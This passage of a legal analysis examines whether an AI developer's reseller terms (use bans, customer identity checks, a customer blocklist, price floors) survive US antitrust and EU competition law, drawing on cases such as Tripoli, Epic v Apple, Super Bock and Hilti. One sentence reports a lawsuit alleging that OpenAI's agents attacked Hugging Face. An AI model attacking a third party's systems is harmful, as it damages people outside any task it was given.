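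The justices called the Society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In their view, an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute, because so many products, from cars to food, can hurt people. The Court later rejected a similar argument from a group of dentists, who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers and said that sharing them would lead patients to make dangerous choices about treatment.

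If read broadly, the engineers' case rules out Tarnwick's reason altogether, but the Society's rule differed from Tarnwick's term. The Society argued that price competition itself was the danger, and its rule could work only by keeping prices up. Tarnwick's ban on malware does not depend on high prices. The Society's rule was also an agreement among competitors that took a choice away from every client. Tarnwick is a single supplier, and the Court noted that one engineer could decide alone not to discuss a price before fully understanding the job. Two justices who agreed with the result wrote that the Court did not need to decide whether benefits other than competition could ever count for the professions.

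Tarnwick could still make the engineers' argument by accident. The most natural defense of clause 3 is that without the clause, Birch would undercut Alder until nobody ran any checks, which is a claim that price competition makes resellers careless. The same defense of clause 1, the price floor, would sound even more like the engineers' argument. Tarnwick would do better to say that it sells a checked service, and that a reseller who skips the checks is selling something worse under the same name. Courts accept arguments like this from a single manufacturer because limits on its own dealers can help it compete with other brands.

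The 1978 opinion also contains a footnote in Tarnwick's favor. The Supreme Court observed that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety, provided that they did not harm competition and that they supported the seller's main aim of keeping people safe or avoiding product liability claims. It cited *Tripoli v. Wella*, a case about hair dye, and footnote 23 of *Sylvania*.

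In that footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that manufacturers can have legitimate reasons besides efficient marketing to control how others sell their products. It said that society increasingly expects manufacturers to take direct responsibility for safety and quality, and cited federal consumer safety and warranty laws as examples. The case was about where a shop could sell televisions, and the Court did not need this remark to decide it, so later courts are free to depart from it. The remark is still good evidence that the justices did not consider safety an improper motive.

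The facts of the Third Circuit's *Tripoli Company v. Wella Corporation* (1970) are closer to Tarnwick's. Wella made about fifty hair dyes, permanent waves and similar products, and packaged all but two of them for professionals. Misuse of many of them could burn the scalp or cause blindness. Tripoli, a wholesaler, had carried the products for more than thirty years when Wella learned that Tripoli was also selling them to the public through a retail business. A Tripoli executive said the firm asked customers whether they knew how to use a dye and turned away those who did not. Wella insisted that Tripoli sell only to licensed beauticians and barbers, and stopped supplying it.

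In 1970 the appeals court ruled for Wella by four votes to three, without a trial. *Schwinn* still made limits on resellers' customers unlawful per se, but the majority held that it did not cover a restriction like this one. The majority considered either protecting the public or avoiding lawsuits a sufficient reason for the restriction, so it did not matter which concerned Wella more. Wella's wholesalers still competed with one another for the same salons, and Tripoli had always sold other brands, so the majority could not see how the restriction would harm competition.

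The three dissenters wanted a trial because they had seen no expert evidence of how dangerous the products were and thought warnings might be enough. Wella had also acknowledged keeping some harmless products from the public "out of loyalty to the hairdressers", and it had acted after other distributors and beauticians complained about Tripoli. A plaintiff today would use facts like these to argue that safety was a pretext.

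*Tripoli* and the two footnotes leave open the most difficult question, which is whether safety can excuse a term that a plaintiff has proved harmful to competition. The 1978 footnote covers only restraints without an anticompetitive effect, and the Third Circuit found no such effect in *Tripoli*. Restraints like that are lawful even without a safety justification. The people at risk in *Tripoli* were also mainly those who would have bought the dye, whereas the owner of a hacked computer has no part in any sale of Tarnwick's model.

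The Ninth Circuit did accept security as a reason for a restraint that harmed competition. Epic argued that security and privacy were social goals, which antitrust law does not consider. The judges answered that Apple was giving buyers what they wanted. In surveys, 50 to 62 percent of iPhone users said security and privacy were an important part of their decision to buy, and Epic's chief executive had chosen an iPhone partly for that reason. Anyone who cared more about cheap apps could buy an Android phone. The judges distinguished the engineers' case because Apple had restricted only its own platform and had not agreed with its competitors to stop competing. But here too, the people who benefited from the security were customers.

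Courts have not settled whether stronger competition in one market can make up for weaker competition in another. In a 1972 case, the Supreme Court doubted that judges could weigh the two. It has since considered benefits in other markets, for example when Kodak argued that its restrictions on repair services protected the quality of its photocopiers. Brunell (2018) lists the rule against counting "out-of-market" benefits among those that *American Express* made uncertain. The Ninth Circuit left the question open in Apple's case, and Google raised it again in its own dispute with Epic. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), Google complained that the trial judge had let the jury consider benefits only in the Android market and not in Google's competition with Apple. Google lost the appeal.

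Even a generous answer might not help Tarnwick, because the benefit in those cases was stronger competition in some market. Avoiding a cyberattack helps a hospital a great deal but doesn't make any market more competitive. When the NCAA, which runs American college sports, asked for lenient treatment because it served higher education, the Supreme Court told it in 2021 to take the request to Congress. An American court would therefore probably refuse to count the safety of strangers as a benefit in itself, though the law is unsettled enough that Tarnwick should still raise the point. Tarnwick has a better chance if it shows how protecting strangers benefits its customers and itself.

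### Safety as quality, trust or liability

Tarnwick's simplest approach is to present the checks as part of the product's quality, as Apple did with the security of its phones. It would need evidence like Apple's, such as surveys or records of customers who asked about screening before they signed.

An argument about trust extends this from one customer to all of them. American Express said that when one shop discouraged cardholders from using their cards, they became less likely to use them anywhere else. The Supreme Court majority called this a negative externality and counted it in the company's favor. A break-in by one of Birch's customers could similarly make buyers wary of every product built on Tarnwick's model, including Alder's. A court can recognize this kind of harm because it falls on firms and customers inside the market.

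Harm to strangers can count indirectly, through the developer's liability. Under *Tripoli*, a manufacturer may restrict sales to protect itself from lawsuits, and the victim of a break-in may have a claim without having bought anything. In the earlier example, with one attacker among 1,000 customers, the checks cost $50,000 and save Tarnwick only $20,000 if the victims cannot recover anything from it. The 999 honest customers would each have to value the checks at about $30 to make up the difference. If Tarnwick has to compensate the victims in full for their $200,000 in losses, the checks save it $220,000. Stricter liability for developers would therefore make their use terms easier to defend under antitrust law.

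Developers already face lawsuits over weak safeguards. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case is about OpenAI's own agents, so it does not establish that a developer is liable for what its customers do.

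Tarnwick has to show a genuine reason of a kind the court accepts, but it does not have to prove that the checks do more good than harm. The burden then returns to Birch. The reason must fit the facts. If customers complain about the checks and never asked for them, Tarnwick cannot credibly call them a mark of quality. If it does not check its direct customers, a judge may suspect that clause 3 exists to burden resellers. The argument also weakens as other developers adopt the same terms, because the Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that buyers could choose a more open platform than Apple's.

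Some dangers barely affect the market. A biological attack, for example, might kill people in countries where Tarnwick has no customers and faces no lawsuits. A court may therefore be unable to count the largest benefit of a ban on weapons work. This should rarely matter in practice, because a plaintiff would first have to prove that the ban harms competition, which would be very hard.

### Less restrictive means

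If the court accepts Tarnwick's reason, Birch can still win by describing a less harmful way to achieve the same result. But the Supreme Court has said that businesses need not choose the least restrictive means, and the Ninth Circuit requires the alternative to be "virtually as effective" without costing significantly more.

Epic's case failed at this point. Epic proposed that Apple treat iPhones like its Mac computers, whose owners can install programs from anywhere online. Software makers may submit a Mac program to Apple for a malware scan, and a program that has not passed one carries a warning. On iPhones, human reviewers also examine each app and would reject, for example, a tic-tac-toe game that asked for health data. The judges accepted that scans alone would miss some frauds that a person would catch. Epic also proposed that Apple keep the human review but allow other stores. The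 judges agreed that users would be just as safe, but Epic had not explained how Apple would then be able to charge for the use of its technology, so this proposal failed too. Birch should therefore present a detailed plan, including what it would cost and who would pay.

Tarnwick can make Birch's task harder by giving a specific reason for clause 3, because Birch's alternative only has to achieve the aim that the court accepts. Many measures could replace the clause if Tarnwick claims only that it promotes "responsible use". But if Tarnwick shows that attackers usually sign up under false names and that passport checks stop them, Birch has to find another measure that stops them.

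Some courts weigh the harm against the benefit even when the plaintiff has found no less restrictive alternative. The Ninth Circuit requires trial judges to do this, although it doubted that the extra step adds much and expected it mostly to confirm the result. After a jury was instructed that it could find liability even if no less restrictive alternative existed, Google (2025) argued in a petition to the Supreme Court that such weighing conflicts with the law elsewhere. A developer in California therefore faces a small risk that a jury will find a safety term unlawful even if nobody can suggest a better one.

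### Clauses 2, 3 and 4 at a small developer

Suppose Tarnwick has 3 percent of the market for access to capable models. All three clauses would almost certainly survive, because resellers that dislike the terms can build on another model and Tarnwick cannot raise prices across the market. A judge might dismiss the case before trial, and the court would not need to decide whether the safety of third parties counts in the clauses' favor.

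This is true even of clause 4, which lets Tarnwick turn away listed customers without giving a reason. A surveillance company that it refuses loses only one of many possible suppliers. A plaintiff would have the best chance if the relevant market were so narrow that Tarnwick had a large share of it, for example if only Tarnwick's model could do a specialized kind of laboratory planning. Being small overall may therefore not protect a developer with an unusual product.

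### The same clauses at a leading developer

Now suppose Tarnwick has 40 percent of the market, and the judge finds that this gives it market power.

Clause 2, the list of banned uses, should still be lawful. A plaintiff would struggle to name an honest business that lost anything, because the clause forbids attacks on computer systems only without the owner's permission, so security testers with a contract can carry on. Copying the bans into their own contracts is little burden for resellers. Wella's restriction excluded even careful amateurs, whereas clause 2 excludes nobody who avoids the listed uses. The main risk is in how Tarnwick interprets the list. For example, a laboratory that develops nerve-agent detectors literally works on chemical weapons. If Tarnwick cut off that laboratory's supplier while selling the laboratory a similar service directly, the supplier might have a good case.

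Clause 3 is more vulnerable because its costs are real and uneven. In the earlier example, monitoring cost a large distributor $2 per customer and a small wrapper $2,000. If many wrappers closed and the rest charged more, Birch could probably prove harm to competition. Tarnwick would cite trust and liability to justify the clause, and its defense would be more convincing if it applied the same checks to its direct customers.

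The case would then probably depend on the alternatives. The maker of a program that only summarizes claims could argue that its product is of little use to an attacker, so lighter checks would protect Tarnwick equally well. A small reseller with a riskier product could ask for a shared checking service. Tarnwick might object to the expense, since the trial judge in Apple's case rejected audits of app makers as an alternative because of the extra cost. That objection would be weak if resellers offered to pay for the service. A leading developer therefore takes a real risk of losing if it imposes clause 3 on every reseller in the same form, but it should win if it adjusts the checks to the danger of each product.

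Clause 4 looks most like Wella's restriction, but Wella's was easy to defend because it relied on a standard set by the state. Pennsylvania required beauticians to pass an exam after 1,250 hours of schooling or a three-year apprenticeship. Under clause 4, Tarnwick itself decides who may buy, and the contract does not specify how.

The list includes military agencies. If resellers used to bid against Tarnwick for army contracts and no longer can, the army will probably pay more, which is evidence of harm. Tarnwick could argue that military use is too dangerous to leave to resellers. That might be true of a reseller with poor security, but it is hard to believe of one that meets the same requirements as Tarnwick's own sales staff. If Tarnwick refused every reseller and then took the contracts itself, a judge could easily conclude that safety was a pretext.

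Surveillance companies are a better example for Tarnwick, provided that it also refuses to supply them directly. It can then point to the risk of misuse and to customers who do not want to share a supplier with such firms. But a plaintiff could easily propose a less restrictive clause, under which Tarnwick would publish its conditions for approval, promise a decision within 30 days and apply the same conditions to its own sales. This would keep out the same dangerous customers at almost no extra cost. A leading developer is therefore more likely to lose on clause 4 as it stands than on either of the other two clauses, especially if it sells to the listed customers itself.

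## What does EU competition law forbid in reseller contracts?

In the United States, Tarnwick could keep clauses 2, 3 and 4 at little risk while its market share stayed small. In the EU, a small share protects most terms in a reseller contract. The exceptions include minimum prices and, usually, limits on whom the reseller may sell to. Limits on customers matter more for safety, because a developer can protect the public without setting a minimum price but may need to keep its model away from particular buyers.

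### From the ban to the safe harbor

A case under Article 101 has up to two stages. First, whoever challenges an agreement must prove that it restricts competition, by object or by effect. The firms that made the agreement can then save it by proving that it meets the four conditions for an exception in Article 101(3).

A restriction by object is harmful enough by nature that nobody has to measure its effects. For any other agreement, the challenger must show an appreciable effect on a factor such as price, output, quality or innovation, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026). This generally requires defining a market and studying how the agreement changes it.

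These categories resemble the American per se rule and rule of reason, but a European defendant can invoke Article 101(3) even for a restriction by object, whereas an American defendant cannot justify a per se violation. However, Article 101(3) requires the defendant to prove much more than the rule of reason does. Under the rule of reason, Tarnwick had to give a genuine reason for clause 3, and Birch then had to show that a less harmful alternative existed. Under Article 101(3), Tarnwick itself would have to prove that no less restrictive clause would achieve the same benefit.

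A clause also falls outside the ban if an agreement that is otherwise harmless to competition could not work without it and it goes no further than necessary. The Commission reads this test narrowly, and a clause does not pass just because the agreement would be harder to carry out or less profitable without it. Other developers sell access without checking every customer's passport, so Tarnwick could hardly rely on this test for clause 3.

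Many suppliers never have to answer these questions, because the European Commission's block exemption for vertical agreements clears their contracts in advance. It applies only if the supplier has no more than 30 percent of the market where it sells and the buyer has no more than 30 percent of the market where it buys. If one cloud distributor made 35 percent of all purchases of model access, its contract with Tarnwick would not be exempt, even if Tarnwick had only 3 percent of sales. Tarnwick's contract with Alder, a small wrapper, would still be exempt.

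Below the ceiling, the exemption covers every vertical restraint that the regulation does not exclude. Article 4 lists the hardcore restrictions, which remove the exemption from the whole agreement. Article 5 lists milder restrictions, such as a duty to buy only from one supplier for more than five years, which normally lose the exemption without affecting the rest of the contract. A price floor is a hardcore restriction, so clause 1 would remove the exemption from clauses 2 and 3 too, however harmless they are.

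Contracts with the largest cloud distributors may not qualify for the exemption, whatever the parties' market shares. It excludes resellers that compete with the supplier upstream and platforms that compete with the sellers they host. A developer that uses AWS or Google as a reseller would therefore probably need an individual assessment.

The Commission can also withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, but it must prove that the agreement restricts competition and fails at least one condition of Article 101(3). If similar restraints cover more than half of a market, the Commission can pass a regulation removing the exemption from that type of term. If all the leading developers imposed clause 3, they could therefore lose the exemption for it even if they had never discussed it with one another.

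### Price floors after Super Bock

According to the European Commission, the hardcore rule on prices covers not only terms like clause 1 but also fixed margins, limits on discounts, bans on advertising below a set price, and threats to stop supplying discounters. Tarnwick may recommend a price or set a maximum, but not if it pressures or pays resellers to treat that price as a minimum. Calling the price in Schedule A a recommendation would therefore not make clause 1 lawful if Tarnwick gave a rebate to every reseller who followed it.

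"Hardcore" and "by object" are separate labels. A restriction is hardcore if it appears on a list, and this determines only whether the block exemption applies. Whether a restriction is "by object" is a conclusion about one agreement, and it determines whether the challenger has to prove effects. The difference used to matter little in practice for price floors. In *Binon* (1985), the EU's highest court dismissed the relevance of context, according to PYMNTS's *Resale Price Maintenance in EU Competition Law*.

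The Court of Justice returned to the question in 2023, in a case about the Portuguese drinks company Super Bock. For more than a decade, the company had sent customers monthly lists of minimum resale prices and monitored whether they followed them. The Portuguese competition authority fined the company and two of its managers €24 million in 2019, according to JD Supra's *Between a Bock and a Hard Place*. White & Case's *EU Court of Justice provides guidance on resale price maintenance* adds that Super Bock could punish distributors by removing discounts or refusing to supply them, and that distributors often asked the company what to charge to avoid this.

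Super Bock argued that the authority had not shown enough harm, and a Lisbon appeals court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. Taylor Wessing's *Super Bock ruling* (2023) reports that the Court of Justice allowed courts to call a price floor a restriction by object only after establishing that the agreement is sufficiently harmful to competition. They have to consider the agreement's terms, aims, and economic and legal context. The Court of Justice left the Portuguese judges to apply this test to Super Bock.

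Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Kanton, in *The impact of the judgment in Case C-211/22 Super Bock*, sees a rejection of the formalistic approach under which the Commission and national authorities had condemned price floors automatically. Wolters Kluwer's *Unravelling the ECJ's Verdict in Case C-211/22* says the Court "reiterates" the existing framework. The Commission's guidelines support the second view. In them, a year before the judgment, the Commission already required an individual assessment for any restriction by object and noted that price floors are not a per se infringement. But a judgment binds authorities in a way that guidelines do not, and a defendant can now insist that an authority explain why a price floor is harmful in its setting.

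European law on price floors is therefore more flexible than *Dr Miles* and much stricter than *Leegin*.

| | *Dr Miles* | EU law | *Leegin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the challenger must prove | A price agreement exists | The agreement is harmful by nature, judged in context; failing that, harmful effects | Harm to competition, normally in a defined market |
| What the supplier can answer | Nothing | It can prove all four conditions of Article 101(3) | It can give a genuine reason, which the challenger may rebut |
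| Whether a small market share helps | No | Not with the block exemption, but it can support a justification | Yes, and it often decides the case |

PSKS, the owner of Kay's Kloset, lost its second attempt against Leegin because it could not describe a plausible market. A European authority could have built a case on Leegin's pledges, its reasons for them and the trade it operated in, without measuring their effect on prices. Leegin would then have had to prove that customers gained from better service.

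The Commission accepts that a supplier might prove this. It gives four examples of when a price floor may be justified: for a limited period after a new product's launch, during a coordinated low-price campaign that usually lasts two to six weeks, to stop one distributor from regularly selling below cost, and to protect shops that give advice before a sale. The last example is *Leegin*'s showroom argument, but the supplier must show that free riding is a real risk, that the price floor gives shops enough incentive to provide the service, and that no realistic alternative restricts competition less.

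Tarnwick would fail the last two conditions, because a price floor alone does not make resellers run the checks, and its contract already contains a less restrictive alternative, clause 3. Tarnwick should delete clause 1 from its European contracts even if an American court would uphold it.

### Which customers may a reseller refuse?

US courts have judged customer restrictions under the rule of reason since *Sylvania*. EU law classes them as hardcore restrictions, as it does price floors, partly because a supplier that controls whom its resellers sell to can divide the single market along national borders.

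The details depend on how the supplier distributes its product. In exclusive distribution, the supplier reserves a territory or customer group for itself or for at most five buyers. In selective distribution, it supplies only resellers that meet set criteria, which promise not to supply resellers outside the system. Tarnwick uses free distribution, offering the same contract to everyone. In principle, it may not restrict where or to whom its resellers sell.

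One exception looks useful for clause 4. Tarnwick may reserve a customer group for itself and forbid resellers to sell to that group actively, which means seeking out its members through visits, emails or targeted advertising. But it may not forbid passive sales, in which the reseller responds to an unsolicited request. Tarnwick could therefore stop wrappers from pitching to intelligence agencies, but not from selling to an agency that approached them first.

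This limit weakens clause 4 most for public bodies. The Commission counts a bid for a public contract as a passive sale, because procurement law is meant to encourage competition between sellers of the same brand. It therefore treats a clause that keeps a reseller out of public tenders as a hardcore restriction. Schedule C includes military agencies, and if one invited bids for access to Tarnwick's model, clause 4 would bar every reseller from bidding without permission.

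Tarnwick cannot defend clause 4 by saying that it only requires approval. The Commission lists prior approval as an indirect way of restricting a reseller's customers, along with ending supply or cutting discounts when the reseller serves customers the supplier wants it to avoid. The Commission also says that a supplier that requires permission for individual online sales may be preventing its resellers from selling effectively online, which is also a hardcore restriction. Wrappers sell mostly online, so clause 4 may be hardcore on both grounds.

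The legal status of monitoring depends on how the supplier uses it. Serial numbers and audits do not restrict competition in themselves, but they can become part of a hardcore restriction if the supplier uses them to control where its product goes. Dr. Miles used serial numbers for that purpose in 1907. Identity checks under clause 3 are acceptable if Tarnwick uses them to find people who write malware. If it uses the same records to catch resellers who sold to an army, the checks help enforce clause 4 and raise the same legal problems as that clause.

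Where Tarnwick may forbid its resellers from actively selling to a reserved customer group, it may also require them to impose that ban on their direct customers, but not on anyone further down the chain. Tarnwick could therefore require a cloud distributor to pass the ban on to a wrapper, but not to make the wrapper pass it on to a firm that resells the wrapper's product.

Selective distribution would give Tarnwick more control over its resellers. Tarnwick could admit only firms with good identity checks. The Commission accepts comparable criteria for online shops, such as secure payment systems. Tarnwick could also forbid members, at every level of trade, to supply resellers outside the system. It could then keep out Birch, the wrapper that skipped the checks. But members must remain free to supply one another, and those that sell to end users must generally be free to sell to any of them.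 The system would not stop a surveillance company from buying the model for its own use.

A developer that is genuinely testing a new model in a limited area or with a limited group of customers, or introducing it in stages, may also forbid its first resellers to sell actively elsewhere. The restriction may fall outside Article 101, but only for as long as the test or introduction requires. Tarnwick could not use this argument to defend a permanent list like Schedule C.

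### Is a list of banned uses a rule about customers?

Suppliers may still regulate how their resellers sell. The exemption covers quality requirements for shops and websites, whatever the distribution system, and even bans on selling through online marketplaces. Clause 2 is harder to classify because it governs what customers do after buying access.

Clause 2 is arguably a rule on use. Article 4's list covers prices, territories, customers, online selling and spare parts, but not what a buyer does with a product. Under clause 2, a reseller may supply an army, a security company or a stranger, provided that none of them does anything in Schedule B. The Commission also treats some limits on use as exempt, such as a copyright owner's rule that buyers of a device may not copy its software and run the copy on other hardware.

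The opposite argument is that Article 4 also covers indirect restrictions. Some customers want a product for only one purpose. If Schedule B banned secret monitoring of other people's phones, a spyware maker could still open an account, but it would have little reason to. A reseller that served it anyway would risk losing its supply, and the Commission lists the threat of cutting off supply as an indirect way to restrict customers.

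The better reading depends on how much lawful trade the ban removes. Compare three rules that Tarnwick might write about computer security:

- Nobody may use the model to attack a computer system without the owner's permission.
- Nobody may use the model for security testing, even with permission.
- No reseller may supply security-testing firms.

The first rule restricts a use, because security firms can still buy the model for their ordinary work. The third clearly restricts customers. The second is written as a rule on use, but it removes most of what a security firm would pay for, so a court might treat it as a restriction on customers too, especially if Tarnwick sold its own testing product.

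Schedule B follows the first pattern and prevents very little lawful trade. The ban on weapons work might restrict a defense laboratory, but the laboratory could still use the model to translate documents or plan deliveries. Clause 2 is therefore best read as a rule on use, and the exemption should cover it below the 30 percent ceiling. The limit on passing restrictions down the chain should not apply, because it concerns sales to customers. Clause 2 is closer to the Commission's example of a copyright condition that reaches the end user.

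Selective enforcement could weaken this position. If Tarnwick cut off a reseller and then served the same customers directly, as in the earlier nerve-agent example, the list would in practice reserve those customers for Tarnwick.

Clause 3 should also qualify for the exemption because it governs how resellers sell. It applies to every customer and excludes only those who fail the check. Tarnwick should let resellers carry out the checks online, since the Commission treats a duty to sell only in the presence of specialized staff as a hardcore restriction on internet sales.

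The reporting duty in clause 3 needs more care, because Tarnwick also sells directly and so competes with its own resellers. The exemption covers information they exchange only if it is directly related to carrying out the contract and necessary to improve production or distribution. A report that a customer tried to build malware is directly related to clause 2, but stopping a criminal improves distribution only on a generous reading of the second condition. A monthly list of every customer and what each one pays would be much harder to defend. Tarnwick should limit reports to the facts of a breach and keep them away from its sales staff.

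### Above 30 percent, and beyond the EU's borders

If Tarnwick crosses the ceiling, it eventually loses the exemption, but its contract does not automatically become unlawful. The challenger still has to prove that the contract restricts competition. A developer whose share first exceeds 30 percent in 2027, for example, keeps the exemption until the end of 2029. The estimates of the enterprise market at the end of 2025 put Anthropic above the ceiling and OpenAI just below it, though a European authority would use its own market definition.

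Clause 2 should survive an individual assessment for the same reasons as in the United States, but Clause 3 is harder to defend in the EU. If a challenger proved that the clause harmed competition, Tarnwick would then have to prove under Article 101(3) that low-risk products need the same monitoring as direct access to the model. A leading developer therefore has even more reason in Europe to match the checks to each product's risk.

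Clause 4 is likely to breach EU competition law whether market shares are above or below the ceiling. The Commission expects an agreement with a hardcore restriction to fall under the ban and considers it unlikely to qualify for exemption under Article 101(3). EU law has a narrow safety exception, but clause 4 as written also covers sales that are not dangerous.

The hardcore list concerns trade within the EU, not sales that leave it. The Commission explains that a ban on exports from the EU does not have the object of restricting competition inside the EU and does not in itself affect trade between member states. Tarnwick may therefore forbid a reseller in Paris to supply a company in Shenzhen.

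Schedule C also lists companies whose owners are in countries that Tarnwick does not serve. If the company in Shenzhen sets up a subsidiary in Dublin, a sale from Paris to Dublin stays within the EU, and a clause that blocks it restricts sales to a customer there. Anthropic adopted its ownership rule in 2025 to deal with such subsidiaries. These are also the cases where the rule is most open to legal challenge in Europe, at least when a developer imposes it on independent resellers. A developer does not face this problem under Article 101 if it itself refuses to supply the subsidiary, without any agreement with a reseller.

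### When does a model license count as technology transfer?

A separate block exemption, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), may apply when a firm receives a copy of a model and not just access to one. It took effect on May 1, 2026, and covers licenses between two firms for patents, software copyright, secret know-how and similar rights, if the licensee uses the technology to produce goods or services. Contracts already in force that met the previous rules have until April 30, 2027 to adapt. The reform does not change "the underlying competition-law logic", according to Cooley's *Europe's New Tech-Licensing Rules* (2026).

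Osborne Clarke's *Competition, antitrust and trade* lists among the core changes that licenses mainly for reselling or distributing software, physically or digitally, now clearly fall under the rules for vertical agreements. The technology transfer rules apply instead if the licensee builds the software into its own product, uses it in an industrial process, or adds significant value by developing it further.

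A company that builds a product on a model's API is probably on the vertical side of this line, because it receives answers from a service and not a copy of the technology. A company that adapts a copy of a model and installs it in a hospital scanner is on the technology transfer side. A cloud distributor that hosts a copy is harder to classify. It mostly passes on the use of someone else's software, which looks like distribution, but it could argue that it uses the copy to produce a computing service.

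It is also uncertain which legal right protects a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. They might qualify as know-how if the developer keeps them secret, but they cannot if anyone can download them.

The classification affects which firms can use an exemption. The technology transfer regulation covers competitors if their combined market share is at most 20 percent, and other firms if neither has more than 30 percent. A developer and a rival that builds the developer's model into a product might therefore qualify, even though the vertical exemption excludes most agreements between competitors. The regulation treats technology that has not yet generated sales as having a market share of zero, which would help a new developer.

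Which rules apply also affects customer restrictions. Under the vertical rules, Tarnwick could not stop a reseller from answering an army's request. In a technology license to a firm that does not compete with it, Tarnwick may reserve a customer group for itself, even one it does not yet serve, and forbid both active and passive sales to that group. A version of clause 4 that keeps military customers for Tarnwick would therefore be much safer in a license for the scanner than in an API contract. But if Tarnwick never intended to supply those customers, it could hardly claim to be reserving them for itself.

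The rules are most favorable to limits on use. A developer may restrict a license to certain technical fields, product markets or industries, which the European Commission calls a field of use restriction. In its example, the owner of a molding technology that can make many plastic products licenses it only for bottles. The exemption covers such limits up to the market-share ceilings. Even above those ceilings, the Commission expects limits between firms that do not compete will usually be lawful, because an owner that could not exclude certain fields might charge more or refuse to license at all.

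Clause 2 instead allows every field except a few. If an owner may confine a licensee to plastic bottles, it should also be able to allow everything but weapons. The Commission wrote these rules for licenses, so they apply to API contracts only by analogy, but they are the best evidence that EU law distinguishes limits on use from limits on customers.

The Commission is less concerned that such a limit hides a customer restriction when the license defines the field by objective technical characteristics of the product. A ban on missile guidance defines the field this way, unlike a ban on sales to defense ministries, which would also cover uses such as payroll.

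## When does EU law accept safety as a reason for a restriction?

Clause 4 bans resellers from supplying military agencies, surveillance companies and other listed groups without Tarnwick's approval. In the EU this is a hardcore restriction, so a small market share does not protect it, but it could still be lawful. Tarnwick might argue that the agreement cannot work without the clause, that it is releasing a new model in stages, that it admits only resellers who meet a fixed standard, or that the benefits outweigh the harm. None of these arguments makes clause 4 lawful as written, but each can support a narrower restriction.

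### Must there be a public ban?

The European Commission accepts in its current guidelines that an agreement with a hardcore restriction falls outside Article 101 if the restriction is objectively necessary to carry out the agreement. Its example is a clause that ensures compliance with "a public ban on selling dangerous substances to certain customers". A chemical company may therefore forbid its distributors to sell a poison to customers who are legally barred from buying it, which prevents only unlawful sales.

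No general law forbids selling model access to armies or surveillance companies, so Tarnwick's list is a private ban. The Commission has used the same example in three editions of its guidelines, and the wording has become less favorable to private bans each time.

| Edition | What the restriction must be | The example | If it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Justified by something about the product | A "general ban" on selling dangerous substances to certain customers | It is not hardcore |
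| 2010 | Necessary for an agreement of that type to exist | A clause needed "to align on a public ban" | It is outside Article 101(1) |
| 2022 | Necessary to carry out the particular agreement | A clause that ensures "compliance with a public ban" | The agreement is outside Article 101(1) |

The 2000 edition was the most favourable to Tarnwick. It did not specify who had to issue the ban, and it required the supplier not to sell to the excluded customers either. That condition would be pointless if the law already stopped everyone from selling to them, so the text seems to allow a company's own ban, provided the company also obeys it. In 2010 the European Commission changed "general" ban to "public" ban. A company could perhaps still "align" voluntarily, for example by following a ban across the whole EU when only one member state had adopted it. The 2022 edition refers to compliance, which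 implies a rule that binds the companies concerned.

However, the public ban is only an example, and the guidelines do not bind the EU courts. Tarnwick could cite Advocate General Ján Mazák's 2011 advice to the EU's highest court in a case about Pierre Fabre, a cosmetics company that required its retailers to sell with a pharmacist physically present, which ruled out online sales. Mazák thought that a private restriction could escape Article 101 if it was proportionate and protected a public good rather than the product's image. Preventing cyberattacks fits that description much better than selling cosmetics does. But the Court did not adopt his test. It noted that it had previously rejected the risk of incorrect use as a reason for banning online sales of non-prescription medicines and contact lenses.

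The Court has more readily accepted some restrictive rules made by professional and sports bodies. In *Wouters* (2002), it let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2023, in a case about football's proposed Super League, it held that this reasoning does not apply to a restriction by object, meaning one that is harmful by nature. Tarnwick would therefore first have to persuade a court that a ban on supplying whole groups of customers is not a restriction of this kind.

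The part of clause 4 that repeats the law is safe under competition law. EU sanctions forbid companies to make economic resources available to listed people and firms, so Tarnwick may require its resellers to refuse them. An American export ban is a harder case, because the guidelines don't specify whose public bans count. Tarnwick can't cite any public ban to justify making resellers refuse an ordinary European army, or a Dublin company whose only problem is an owner in a country that Tarnwick does not serve.

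### Hilti and the policing of dangerous products

The leading judgment on companies that police safety themselves is *Hilti v Commission* (1991, available free on BAILII). Hilti made nail guns and the cartridge strips and nails they use. Two small firms, Eurofix and Bauco, sold nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Hilti made customers who wanted its cartridge strips buy its nails too, and it tried to keep the strips from its competitors. It argued that its competitors' nails were substandard and that it owed a duty of care to people who used its guns.

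The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, rejected this defense and upheld a fine of 6 million ecus, the predecessor of the euro. Hilti had 70 to 80 percent of the market for nails that fitted its guns, which made it dominant. British authorities could enforce laws against dangerous products and misleading claims, but Hilti had never asked them to act. Hilti said a complaint would have hurt its competitors more than its own measures did. The court replied that an official ban would not have infringed any legitimate right of those competitors, and that if the authorities had refused to impose one, Hilti could hardly have kept up its accusations. The court held that it was "clearly not the task" of a dominant company to remove products it considered dangerous.

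Hilti's conduct also made its safety concern hard to believe. According to the Commission, Hilti had told its salesmen not to put criticism of the other nails in writing, never raised the matter with the rival manufacturers, and failed to take even basic steps to warn users. The court noted that Hilti had no independent studies from the time showing that the nails were dangerous. Lexploria, a legal research service, records that Hilti appealed on market definition and the burden of proof, and lost in 1994.

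Tarnwick can distinguish the case on three grounds. Hilti was dominant, and the court applied what is now Article 102, not Article 101. Hilti acted against other companies' nails, whereas Tarnwick limits the sale of its own model. Hilti could also have asked British authorities to ban dangerous nails, but Tarnwick has no similar option because no European authority decides which companies may buy access to a model.

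The last argument is weaker than it looks. The court said that if no binding standards existed for nails, the solution lay in "appropriate laws and regulations", not in measures by the makers of nail guns. It also refused to let a company's own reading of its product liability duties override competition law. In the United States, by contrast, avoiding liability is among Tarnwick's better arguments. *Hilti* does not settle whether EU law allows clause 4, but it would weigh heavily against a leading developer. Any developer that plans to cite safety should commission independent tests before it imposes a restriction, and should report the results to the authorities.

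### Releasing a new model in stages

The Commission is more willing to accept restrictions when a supplier introduces a new product gradually. Suppose Tarnwick's next model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In January it offers the model through three resellers to 300 vetted security teams, so they can fix their systems before attackers have the same tool. It plans to open the model to everyone in June.

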